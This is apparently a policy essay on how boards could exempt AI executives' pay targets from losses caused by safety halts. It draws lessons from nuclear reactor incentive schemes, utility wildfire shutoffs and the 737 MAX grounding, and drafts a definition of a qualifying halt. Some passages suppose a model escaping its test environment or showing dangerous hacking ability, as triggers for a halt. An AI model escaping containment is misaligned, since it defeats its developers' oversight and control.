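| Crystal River 3 reactor, Florida, 1986 | The utility, to repair a pump shaft | Part of an $820,000 penalty | Counted at first, then excluded |
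| Peach Bottom reactors, Pennsylvania, from 1987 | The federal safety regulator | $3.3 million to $5.9 million for one reactor in one month | Counted in part by New Jersey's scheme for 1989 |
| Wildfire power shutoffs, California | The utilities | Falls largely on customers without power | One utility scores how fast it restores power |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | The federal aviation regulator | At least $540 million at American Airlines | Profit adjusted for a settlement with Boeing |

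### How states rewarded reactors for running

When a reactor stops, its owner has to replace the lost output by generating or buying more expensive electricity. Utilities normally pass such costs on to their customers. From the late 1970s, some states limited how much a utility could pass on if a reactor ran too little, and many of those states also let the utility keep part of the savings if it ran a lot. Martin, Baker and Olson (1991), in *Incentive Regulation of Nuclear Power Plants by State Regulators*, counted 21 incentive schemes in 16 states, covering 60 reactors. They did the survey for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator.

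Many schemes used the capacity factor, a reactor's actual output as a percentage of the most it could have produced. Massachusetts adopted one for the Pilgrim reactor in November 1989. The owner, Boston Edison, lost $1 million for each percentage point below 60%, up to $30 million a year, and gained $1 million for each point above 76%, up to $15 million. One percentage point is 3.65 days of full output, so once the capacity factor was below 60%, each further day of shutdown cost about $274,000.

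The company neither gained nor lost between 60% and 76%, so a reactor on course for 76% could stop for 58 days, for any reason, without a penalty.

A board could build a similar flat range into a revenue award. If the example chief executive received the same number of shares at any revenue from $46 billion to $52 billion, the halt that cost $4 billion wouldn't reduce the award. The committee wouldn't have to judge the halt or estimate the loss. But the executive would also receive the full award after losing $4 billion through bad management.

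The state schemes changed companies' revenue, not executives' pay. In 1986, New York's regulator did propose cash bonuses for employees at reactors that qualified for a safety reward, but it later withdrew the proposal.

### Why the NRC worried about thresholds

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) feared that a utility might "hurry work, take short cuts, or delay a shutdown for maintenance" to meet a performance target. In October 1990 its commissioners approved a draft policy statement for public comment (Chilk, 1990, *Policy Statement on Economic Performance Incentive Regulation and Associated Monitoring Activities*). According to the draft, state incentive schemes "should not create incentives to operate a plant when it should be shut down". The chairman thought the statement unnecessary at that time but agreed to publish the draft.

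Fourteen of the 37 responses came from state utility commissions, most of which said that rational schemes did not harm safety. Many utilities wanted the NRC to discourage the schemes. NRC staff made only minor changes before sending the agency's commissioners a final version, *Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives*, in May 1991.

In the statement, the NRC criticised short measurement periods and sharp thresholds, under which a utility that narrowly misses a target pays most or all of the cost of replacement power. It suggested a reasonably broad range of performance with no reward or penalty, and averaging results over three or four years, which could account for refuelling, bad weather and other periodic events. It also suggested that states might base targets on the industry average or let a utility offset a bad year with a good one. These changes would soften the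 penalty for a safety shutdown, but the NRC did not ask states to exclude such shutdowns from the performance measures.

New Jersey had already removed a sharp threshold. Under its 1987 rules, a utility paid nothing if its reactors averaged 60%, but at 59% it paid 20% of the cost of replacing all the output between 59% and the 70% target. If each percentage point cost $1 million to replace, dropping from 60% to 59% would cost the utility $2.2 million. Under the revised rules, which took effect in 1990, penalties began at 65% and applied only to output below that level, so the first point below 65% would cost $300,000.

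The NRC's reasoning also supports replacing the all-or-nothing award in the earlier example with a sliding scale, whether or not the board adopts an exemption.

### Which reactor shutdowns the states excluded

Arkansas did not exempt shutdowns ordered by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or inspections prompted by events at other plants, from its reactor performance targets, according to *Incentive Regulation of Nuclear Generation Facilities by State PUCs* (Saltzman, 1984). From 1980, Arkansas Power and Light had to pay the full cost of replacement power when a reactor ran below its target, but only 10% of that cost from the 31st day of a continuous shutdown.

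Suppose replacement power cost $500,000 a day. A 30-day shutdown would cost the utility up to $15 million, and each day after that would cost only $50,000. If the utility restarted the reactor and then had to stop it for another 30 days, it could lose $15 million more. Saltzman noted that the utility might therefore keep the reactor closed longer than necessary. The larger danger was probably that a utility would put off a short shutdown because the first days were the most expensive.

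In 1983 Arkansas limited the full penalty to 30 days in any 12 months. The utility had by then paid large penalties, and it said it weighed operating decisions carefully so that the money did not obscure safety concerns. It paid about $130 million in penalties from 1980 to 1987, then earned small rewards in 1988 and 1989.

It would have been hard to exclude federal requirements with a fixed allowance. The consultancy S. M. Stoller, whose work Saltzman summarised, found that modifications required by the NRC reduced capacity factors by less than one percentage point on average before 1976. For pressurised-water reactors, a common type, the reduction was more than 16 points by 1979 and about seven by 1981 and 1982. A state that set an allowance in 1975 would have been badly wrong four years later. An AI developer's board could make the same mistake if it fixed the number of days or the amount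 of revenue that an exemption covers for years.

Other states decided case by case. Florida's utility regulator could exclude a reactor from the calculation, and it excluded Crystal River 3 in the summer of 1986, during a six-month outage to repair a coolant pump shaft. The utility received an $820,000 penalty for the previous scoring period, partly because of earlier months of what seems to have been the same outage.

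In Georgia and Pennsylvania, excluding a reactor from the performance formula could lead to a tougher review. Under a scheme that began in 1990, Pennsylvania excluded any Philadelphia Electric reactor that was out of service for more than 120 consecutive days or had a capacity factor below 50% for the year. The formula would have charged the company between 20% and 40% of the cost of replacement power. After an exclusion, the state could instead investigate and refuse to let the company recover any of that cost it had incurred imprudently, so the company might pay nothing or everything, depending on whether it was at fault.

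A similar rule for executives would exclude a long halt from the revenue test and have the committee examine how the danger arose. This would be fairer than an automatic adjustment if the executive had been careless. But an executive who feared the review might keep the halt short enough to avoid it.

Exclusions can protect a decision to keep operating as well as a decision to stop. Southern California Edison kept a reactor at San Onofre running at reduced power past its scheduled shutdown to meet summer demand. This lowered the reactor's capacity factor to 54.6%, just under the 55% at which penalties began, and the state reduced the resulting penalty under a California rule. The postponed shutdown was planned, not an emergency.

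### How Pennsylvania divided the blame at Peach Bottom

On 31 March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut both reactors at its Peach Bottom plant and keep them shut until the agency approved a restart plan. Customers would normally have paid most of the cost of replacement power. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *PUC vs. PECO; Barasch vs. PECO* (1989) records how an administrative law judge proposed to divide that cost.

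Unit 2 had already stopped for refuelling on 13 March, so part of the dispute was about why that work had taken so long. The judge assessed each delay separately. For example, mistakes in moving the reactor's control blades had added 1.7 days, and problems in exchanging the control rod drives had added 6.4. The judge blamed the company for 14.3 days in total and recommended that it pay the replacement cost for them. The judge excused another 12.3 days, including four spent repairing a water pump.

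The company also wanted customers to pay for 15 days of the outage, arguing that Unit 3 would have needed to shut down for that long even without the NRC's order. The judge found that it had not proved this. A compensation committee would also have to estimate how much delay would have happened without a safety halt, but it would leave those days out of the exemption. If ordinary engineering problems would have made an AI model 30 days late anyway, a 90-day safety halt that began on the planned release date cost the company only 60 days of sales.

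Even the cost of a single month was disputed. For Unit 3 in April 1987, the state commission first estimated $5.85 million and the company $3.3 million. The judge provisionally set the figure at $5.59 million and recommended recalculating it with a computer simulation of the power system. In May 1989, more than two years after the shutdown, the commissioners voted to use a different method.

These estimates were for a product with a known maximum output and a price the parties could look up, yet the lowest was 56% of the highest. If estimates of the example company's loss varied as much, and the highest was $4 billion, the lowest would be about $2.3 billion. That would still cover the company's $2 billion shortfall, but if the shortfall were slightly larger, whether the estimate covered it would depend on the method used.

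New Jersey dealt with the same shutdown through its own scheme, because one of its utilities, Public Service Electric and Gas, owned 42.5% of the plant. The utility's reactors averaged 54.8% in 1987 and 49.0% in 1988, and it paid penalties of $19.6 million and $22.5 million. The calculation for 1989 left out Unit 3 entirely and Unit 2 until July. With those exclusions, the average was 72.0% and the utility paid no penalty.

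Martin, Baker and Olson give no reason for the exclusion, but it could easily have prevented a penalty. If the excluded capacity had been a quarter of the total and had produced nothing, counting it would have lowered the average to 54% and triggered a penalty.

### Did the schemes make reactors less safe?

The NRC believed the schemes had only a small influence on safety. New Jersey's utilities testified in 1989 that the scheme there had not measurably harmed the safe operation of their reactors. They had an incentive to say so, since admitting that they had run a reactor unsafely for money would have put them in serious trouble with the NRC.

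Spending records are more objective. In *An Analysis of the Impacts of Economic Incentive Programs* (1996), Kavanaugh and Monroe examined reactor spending from 1986 to 1990, allowing for differences such as plant age and size. They estimated that plants in states with incentive schemes spent about $2.3 million a year more on operations and maintenance than plants elsewhere. Averaged over all plants, the increase was slightly over 1%.

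This provides some evidence against the fear that utilities would neglect maintenance to save time or money, but little about whether they delayed shutdowns. Kavanaugh and Monroe left the effect on safety to later research and did not compare schemes that excluded some shutdowns with schemes that excluded none.

A settlement approved in 1988 gave Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a large Californian utility, a strong incentive to maintain its Diablo Canyon reactors without excluding any shutdowns. PG&E earned revenue from the reactors only when they generated electricity, and for 28 years it would bear the risk of equipment failures, long outages and new safety rules. The company reported that it had raised its operating and maintenance budgets by 20–25% and preferred to stop a reactor for maintenance rather than run it in poor condition.

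That is the company's own account, from the early years of the settlement. But the reasoning holds for an owner that expects to run the same machine for decades, because a week of repairs may prevent a year's closure later. It also favours share awards with long vesting periods. It applies less well to an executive who may leave in three years, or to a model that the company will replace within months.

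The NRC separately objected to Pilgrim's scheme because it also tied Boston Edison's revenue to the NRC's own ratings of the plant. The company could gain up to $3 million or lose up to $6 million depending on its rating. Reactor staff often told inspectors about problems that a routine inspection might miss, and the NRC worried that they would stop if a bad rating cost their employer money. It also held that financial incentive programmes should give safety as much weight as production.

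A safety-halt exemption would affect disclosure differently, because the executive would need evidence of a real danger to qualify and so would have a reason to let engineers write their concerns down. But if the board also reduced the award for careless work, the same documents could count against the executive.

### Power shutoffs in California

California utilities sometimes cut power to parts of their networks in dry, windy weather so that damaged lines can't start fires. The utilities decide when to make these "public safety power shutoffs", so they resemble a voluntary halt by an AI developer more closely than NRC-ordered shutdowns do.

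A shutoff to prevent fires can make a utility look unreliable. A standard measure of reliability, the System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI), is the average time customers spend without power. If a utility with 5 million customers cut off 500,000 of them for 48 hours, and the index counted the shutoff, the average would rise by 4.8 hours. An executive whose bonus depended on SAIDI would then lose money for preventing a fire. If the index excluded the shutoff, the executive would not have that reason to hesitate, but would also have less reason to keep the shutoff short.

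San Diego Gas & Electric's 2021 bonus plan deals with part of this problem by adding a separate safety goal alongside SAIDI, the average time taken to restore each circuit after a shutoff. The company counts that time only from the "okay to patrol", when crews may begin checking the lines. Under the restoration goal, executives therefore don't lose bonus pay for keeping the power off while the weather is dangerous, only for reconnecting people slowly afterwards.

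An AI developer's board could do the same by leaving out the days when a model was unsafe and scoring how quickly the company returned it to sale after independent reviewers cleared it. Someone other than the executive would need to clear the model, because otherwise the executive could choose when the scored period began.

PG&E has also rewarded preparation for shutoffs. Its long-term pay plan for 2020 to 2022 included a goal for the number of substations that could keep their power during a shutoff of high-voltage lines, according to PG&E's *Long Term Incentive Plan LTIP Target Setting* (2020). With more such substations, fewer customers would lose power, which should make a shutoff easier to order. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer might be a goal for keeping an older, safer model ready to replace a halted one.

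State law also shapes these pay plans. A board policy that PG&E (2020) adopted as it left bankruptcy restates the requirements of California's Assembly Bill 1054. Executive pay must promote safety as a priority, protect the public and the utility's finances, and use measurable and enforceable performance measures. The company must submit its pay structure to a state wildfire safety agency for approval.

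PG&E (2021) told the agency that it had rebuilt its bonus and share plans to be based largely on measurable reductions in risk. One measure in the 2021 bonus plan was the number of fires that the company's equipment started. A line with no power can't start a fire, so this measure gave executives a direct financial reason to order a shutoff, which could outweigh a penalty for poor reliability.

These requirements encourage shutoffs without excluding them from performance measures. The fire goal also shows how hard it can be to set a safety target on time. PG&E's submissions in January and March 2021 did not include a target for it because auditors were still checking the previous year's figures. The company was still revising this part of the plan on 4 June, five months into the year that the bonus covered, according to a supplement to its *Executive Compensation Approval Request* (2021).

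The state also requires large utilities to report on their safety measures every year. According to PG&E's *Safety Performance Metrics Report* (2025), they must provide up to ten years of data, identify which measures affect the pay of managers at director level and above, and describe their controls against bias. Outsiders can therefore compare a pay target with years of past results. An AI developer has no comparable accident record for judging its executives, and the accidents that matter most may be too rare to measure performance by.

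### Who was at fault for the 737 MAX grounding

American Airlines had a strong case for adjusting its executives' bonuses after the grounding, because it had neither designed the aircraft nor ordered it out of service. Boeing would have had a much weaker case, because it designed the aircraft and the cost of the grounding was at least partly a result of its own work. Excluding that cost would have hidden what the board needed to judge. An AI developer that halts its own model is in Boeing's position, unless it halts because of a flaw in another company's software, in which case it is closer to American's.

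Whether to exclude a grounding from executive pay measures should depend on more than who was at fault. An airline's executives had no choice once the regulator had grounded the aircraft, so an exclusion could make their pay fairer but could not lead them to ground it sooner. A manufacturer's executives can act before the regulator does, so an exclusion may do more to encourage an early halt there, even though the manufacturer, being at fault, has the weakest claim to one.

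### Where the comparison with an AI developer fails

An outside order makes an exclusion easier to administer. The NRC's order at Peach Bottom had a date and an official text, and the company could not have invented it to protect its revenue. The order did not show that the company was blameless, as the judge's findings on the refuelling work make clear. A voluntary halt comes with no such order, and a company could invent the reason for it. California's shutoffs are voluntary too, but anyone can check the wind speed and humidity afterwards, whereas the test results that lead to an AI halt usually stay inside the company.

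The exclusions also cost different people money. When a state excused a utility, customers paid more for electricity. A compensation committee that excuses a missed target gives one executive shares, possibly worth hundreds of millions of dollars, at the other shareholders' expense. Investors could reasonably demand better evidence than Florida's regulator needed to exclude a broken reactor from a six-month performance score.

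Competition is probably the biggest difference between utilities and AI developers. A utility's customers generally can't switch to another local network during a shutdown, and they need as much electricity when the reactor restarts as they did before. An AI developer's losses may continue after a halt ends if customers have moved to a competitor. A measure that leaves out only the days of the halt, as some states left out a closed reactor, would then protect the executive from only part of the loss.

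## Which halts should qualify, and who should decide?

An exemption should cover a halt that an executive orders as a precaution, if people with no stake in the pay award later confirm that the danger justified it. Covering only halts that follow a government order or a crossed safety threshold would make eligibility easier to check, but would probably have excluded the training delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026. Executives shouldn't certify halts that affect their own pay, although Anthropic and OpenAI both leave the main safety decisions to their executives.

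### Five possible triggers

| Trigger | Halts it would miss | False claims it would admit |
|---|---|---|
| A government order | Every voluntary halt | Few, though some orders have nothing to do with safety |
| A threshold in the company's safety framework | Halts over dangers that the framework doesn't list or the company hasn't confirmed | Many, because a threshold usually stays crossed |
| An outside evaluator's finding | Urgent halts, and dangers the evaluator never saw | Few, unless the company can choose a friendly evaluator |
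| A board decision | Halts that can't wait for a meeting | Some, if the directors are close to the executive |
| The chief executive's judgement | Halts that someone else orders | The most |

**A government order** is the easiest trigger to verify. But like Tesla's clause on outside events, an exemption limited to orders would give the executive a reason to wait for one before halting. Some orders also arise from disputes over exports or government contracts. A board might want to excuse those losses, but doing so wouldn't make anyone more willing to halt.

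Companies often can't tell whether they have crossed a threshold, so it is a less objective test than it sounds. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra, and slowed the model's development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). An exemption that required a confirmed crossing would not have protected an executive who halted development while the evidence was still uncertain.

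Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research has the opposite problem. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company decided it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model did not meet the threshold. If crossing the threshold were enough for a halt to qualify, almost any later delay to a stronger model could qualify, including one caused by a late chip delivery. The exemption therefore has to require a connection between the halt and a particular danger.

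**An outside evaluator** would reject more false claims but needs time. Anthropic's external review procedure allows a week to send reviewers a risk report and asks for their comments within another 30 days. An executive who learns that a model has escaped from its test environment can't wait that long.

A board can meet within days and could approve a halt that has already begun. Letting the chief executive decide is the fastest option and the easiest to abuse, since a chief executive could describe an ordinary engineering delay as a safety measure.

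The award could use separate triggers for the halt and the pay protection. The chief executive could start the halt immediately, and the pay protection would depend on what the board and an evaluator conclude afterwards.

### What the safety frameworks require

The first version of Anthropic's framework, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, contains a narrower commitment to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for AI-accelerated research.

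- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

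In other cases, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment". In a note on an earlier revision, Anthropic (2026) says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

The policy probably didn't require the November delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic would therefore have struggled to show that no competitor was close behind, and it has not announced that all its competitors can make a strong case for safety. An exemption limited to halts that the policy requires would probably have excluded the company's first major halt since its shares began trading.

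The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two capability levels. OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For "Critical" capability, the framework requires safeguards "during development, irrespective of deployment plans". That could mean stopping a training run, but the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

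Google DeepMind is Alphabet's AI laboratory. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework allowed the company to pause deployment or further development until adequate safeguards were available, but didn't require it to.

A board could use these documents as evidence that a danger was serious, but they are too conditional to define which halts qualify.

### How revising the framework would change the award

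Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, including five between February and July 2026. The trigger could easily change several times before an executive's three-year award vests.

Changes to a safety policy's wording can affect which halts qualify. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set the research threshold at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. By July, Anthropic had specified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools greatly accelerated research but other obstacles kept the overall pace of progress constant. An executive who halted training in that situation might have qualified for the exemption under the February wording but not the July wording.

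Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing it, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects most of Anthropic's directors. With an exemption tied to the framework, a chief executive who expected a delay could propose a new threshold that happened to cover it. The board could also become reluctant to add a sensible threshold because it would make the exemption more generous. (There is one benefit: executives who weakened the framework would also weaken their own pay protection.)

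The award could refer permanently to the version of the company's safety policy in force when the award is granted. That would prevent manipulation through later revisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, points out that "Anthropic has always had the ability to revise the RSP", including its main commitments. But the fixed wording might miss unforeseen dangers, much as a fixed allowance for reactor modifications would have become outdated in the 1970s.

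It would be safer to put the definition in the award agreement and treat the framework only as evidence. The committee should ignore any revision the company made after discovering the danger.

### A draft definition

The award agreement might include these terms:

> A qualifying halt is a decision to stop, delay or restrict the training, internal use or release of an identified AI system, mainly because of a risk of serious harm from the system's misuse, theft or uncontrolled behaviour. The company must have had a written, dated plan to go ahead before it discovered the risk. A halt can qualify even if the company's own mistake created the risk. Anyone with authority over the system may start the halt. The board's safety committee will make a provisional ruling within 14 days and, after receiving an outside evaluator's report, a final ruling within 45 days. It will decide whether the evidence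 available at the time justified the halt. A government order that gives a safety reason is sufficient evidence of the risk. A crossed threshold in the company's safety framework is relevant evidence but is not enough on its own. The halt begins on the planned date and ends when the company resumes, or 14 days after it meets the written conditions for resuming, whichever is earlier. Days on which another cause would have delayed the system do not count towards the halt, nor does any effect that the compensation committee allowed for when it set the target.

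The last part of term 6 corrects a problem in the earlier model clause, which could compensate an executive twice for revenue lost because of a halt in a previous year. Suppose the company halts training in November. When the committee sets the next year's revenue target in February, it already knows about the halt, so it lowers the target from $50 billion to $47 billion. Adding back the lost $3 billion at the end of the year would count the same loss twice.

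### Testing the definition

| Case | Does it qualify? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes, if Anthropic had planned a wider release | It limited access because of the model's hacking ability |
| The National Security Agency reportedly asks OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, December 2026 | Not on the facts so far | Neither company has announced a pause |
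| A regulator blocks a release under the proposed MONITOR Act | Yes, if the order gives a safety reason | Ordinary approval time doesn't count |
| AI companies agree to slow down | Only for identified systems | The next targets should allow for the slowdown |
| OpenAI pauses its largest training run after a security failure, August 2026 | Yes | The company's fault is a separate matter |
| A 90-day halt begins while the company is short of computing capacity for 40 days | 50 days qualify | The shortage would have caused the other 40 days of delay |
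| Anthropic delays training its next model, November 2026 | Probably | The danger was uncertain, but there was outside evidence of rapid progress |

**Claude Mythos Preview.** Instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The restriction lasted about two months, until 9 June 2026, when Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. That would probably justify the caution. The committee would find it harder to establish whether Anthropic had ever planned to sell this version to everyone. If Anthropic had always intended a limited preview, there was no general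 release to halt.

The two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked them to pause this research and limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Their joint statement of 5 December announced no pause, though they had restricted access to the findings. If either company complied by limiting what its researchers could do with an unreleased model, the restriction could qualify. But a request isn't an order, so the committee would have to judge the danger itself, perhaps from secret evidence that an outside evaluator wasn't allowed to see. The company would probably lose little revenue.

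Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which is not law, would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If every application took 60 days, a competent company would plan for that, and only a refusal or an unexpected extension would count as a halt. The committee should also exclude delays caused by a poor application.

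**An agreed slowdown.** Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalled an earlier proposal for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together. If companies agreed to train no model above a certain size for six months, each could identify the system it had postponed, but if they agreed only to go more slowly, nobody could separate the effect from ordinary delays. Each company might lose less than if it halted alone, because competitors would have less chance to take its customers. The companies would also need to make sure their agreement didn't break competition law.

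OpenAI stopped its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence about Astra's hacking ability as background. OpenAI's security failure in the incident shouldn't disqualify the halt, since the board can penalise careless work separately.

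OpenAI paused the run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of its framework. Time spent on the safeguards should qualify. If the safeguards were ready and the company was only waiting to finish the new framework, the committee would need a reason to count those days.

**Scarce computing capacity.** Safety problems and shortages could easily overlap. Mowshowitz (2026) put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and expected the company to need more. In the table's example, only the 50 days after the shortage ends count. If the shortage lasted 100 days, none would count. The committee could check suppliers' delivery dates and the company's records of which projects had booked the chips.

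Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei, the chief executive, wanted time to improve the model's alignment with human intentions and the security of its weights, the learned settings that someone could steal. No incident prompted the decision, but METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The committee can assess that estimate and the company's own finding on 10 November, as well as Amodei's opinion.

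A market-value target would have needed no adjustment that day, because the shares rose 15.9% to $106.45. Each co-founder's holding of about 240 million shares gained some $3.5 billion. This one case is encouraging for executives who fear investors will punish a halt, but the delay may not explain the rise. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that rumours about a breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated over the weekend.

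### How Anthropic and OpenAI decide

At Anthropic, specialists draft a risk report and colleagues comment on it. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release. They send their decision to the board and the trust afterwards.

The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because other developers' systems already create similar risks. The policy has no equivalent requirement for a halt, so executives can stop quickly.

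That arrangement makes sense for safety decisions but not for pay. If Anthropic gave its chief executive a revenue award with an exemption, the chief executive could help decide both that a model was too dangerous and, in effect, that the missed target didn't matter. The officer's involvement wouldn't solve this if the officer held a similar award or depended on the chief executive for promotion. Without an exemption, the chief executive would have the opposite conflict and would lose money by finding the safeguards inadequate. Neither conflict affects the Amodeis' known awards, which have no performance targets left to meet.

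OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Employees who test for danger are also poorly placed to certify their bosses' pay. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whoever is right, members of an internal team know that the company's managers can reorganise it.

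### Who should certify a halt

| Certifier | Independence | Access | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board safety committee | Good if its members hold no performance awards and have no close ties to the executive | Can demand company records | Strong on the business, often weaker on AI |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees have no financial interest, but founders and employees together may be able to overrule them | Regular briefings, and can request an external review | Covers AI safety, security and public policy |
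| Outside evaluators | Good if the company can't choose or dismiss them alone | Depends on what the company agrees to show them | Strongest on technical dangers, weak on lost sales |

Anthropic has a board safety and risk committee. A similar committee at another developer could decide which halts qualify using the same information as management, and it would answer to shareholders. But directors rely heavily on what executives tell them, and few could judge for themselves whether a model's test results were alarming.

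**The trust** has a stronger claim to independence, because its trustees have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic, they have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Before then, Anthropic chose the reviewers after consulting the trust.

Mowshowitz concluded from the company's filing that the founders and employees could together overrule the trust, and called it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Outside shareholders would also struggle to enforce the trust's terms. Sharma notes that to sue, they must have held at least 10% of a defined class of votes for a year, and must keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. Most other developers have no comparable trust to consult.

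**Outside evaluators** know most about the technical danger. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Amodei wrote that the company had also begun working with embedded evaluators, who are supposed to have access like that of employees. Anthropic's policy bars external reviewers from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. It also advises against choosing a reviewer whose revenue depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. According to the policy, there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for this kind of review.

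Evaluators who think AI development is too fast may be reluctant to reject any halt, even a weakly justified one. They also have no particular skill at judging whether a company was short of chips or would have missed its launch date anyway.

An evaluator should report on the danger, a safety committee of directors without performance awards should decide whether the halt qualified, and the compensation committee should then calculate the loss. The trust could approve the evaluator at Anthropic, and the independent directors could do so at other companies. The chief executive and the safety officer should supply evidence but have no vote. If the safety committee disagreed with the evaluator, it should have to publish its reasons, leaving out details that could help someone misuse the model.

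An executive also needs an answer quickly, because doubt about the exemption weakens its effect. A favourable provisional ruling within 14 days would remove much of that doubt. It should exempt the days before the final ruling even if the evaluator later disagrees, unless the executive concealed or misstated evidence. Without that protection, the executive would take a financial risk by halting before the report was ready.

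### Partial halts

Companies often restrict a system without stopping all work on it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, besides delaying pretraining, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and limited internal use of one model until it had done more testing. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work.

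Halts to release, training and internal use could all qualify if the company identified the systems affected and had planned to go ahead with the halted activity. Moving employees shouldn't qualify by itself. Doing so may slow many products a little, but companies reassign people constantly, and no committee could reliably calculate the delay.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research into stronger capabilities. The first wait might disrupt an existing plan, but later ones are an ordinary part of the schedule, and the compensation committee should set targets that allow for them.

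For a clock extension, the committee could count a partial halt in proportion to the business it affects. If a company withholds a model for 90 days from customers who account for 40% of its planned revenue, the extension would be 36 days. An add-back needs no adjustment, because the estimate of lost revenue already covers only the affected customers.

A training halt may also delay the release by less time than the halt lasts. Anthropic continued its smaller experiments during its halt, which Amodei expected to "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". If a company stops training for 42 days but its researchers use that time to shorten later work by 12 days, the model reaches customers 30 days late, and the committee should count 30 days.

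### When a halt starts and ends

The halt should be counted from the date when the company would otherwise have gone ahead. If an executive decides on 1 May to cancel a release planned for 1 June, the company loses no sales from that model in May. The announcement date would be a poor substitute because it can come later. Anthropic announced its delay on the last day of November, the month in which it had planned to begin training.

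An executive could exaggerate the loss by claiming that a model had been almost ready. The company should prove the planned launch date with a document from before it discovered the danger, such as a launch schedule that the board had seen. If the plan gives only a month, the award could be based on the last day of that month. This would slightly undercount the length of some genuine halts, but it would reduce disputes.

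Choosing the end date is harder. Anthropic plans to extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. That flexibility may be good for safety, but a compensation committee can't tell from "satisfied" when the halt stops qualifying. Sharma recommends specifying what must change before a company restarts. A company worried about theft might require that an outside team try for a month to copy the model's weights and fail. If a model had escaped its test environment, the company might wait until engineers had closed the route it used and evaluators had found no others.

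The executive should propose the conditions for ending the halt within the first 14 days, and the safety committee should approve them with its provisional ruling. New evidence might justify stricter conditions later, but the executive shouldn't be able to change them alone. Otherwise an executive whose company was still short of its target could prolong the halt, or one under pressure from investors could declare the problem solved.

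Once the company meets the conditions, it may need time to rebook computing capacity or notify customers. The draft allows 14 days for this. Any further delay is an ordinary business problem, even if it would not have happened without the halt.

Some dangers have no known solution, so the company might never meet the conditions. In that case, the exemption shouldn't continue for years as if the abandoned model were about to go on sale. For an annual target, the protection could end when the committee sets the next target, because the committee can then plan for a business without that model. For an award lasting ten years, the board could limit each extension to one year and review the case if the danger remained. The executive could still refuse to release the model after the protection ended, but would no longer get credit for sales that nobody expected the company to make.

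## How could executives abuse the exemption, and what would limit it?

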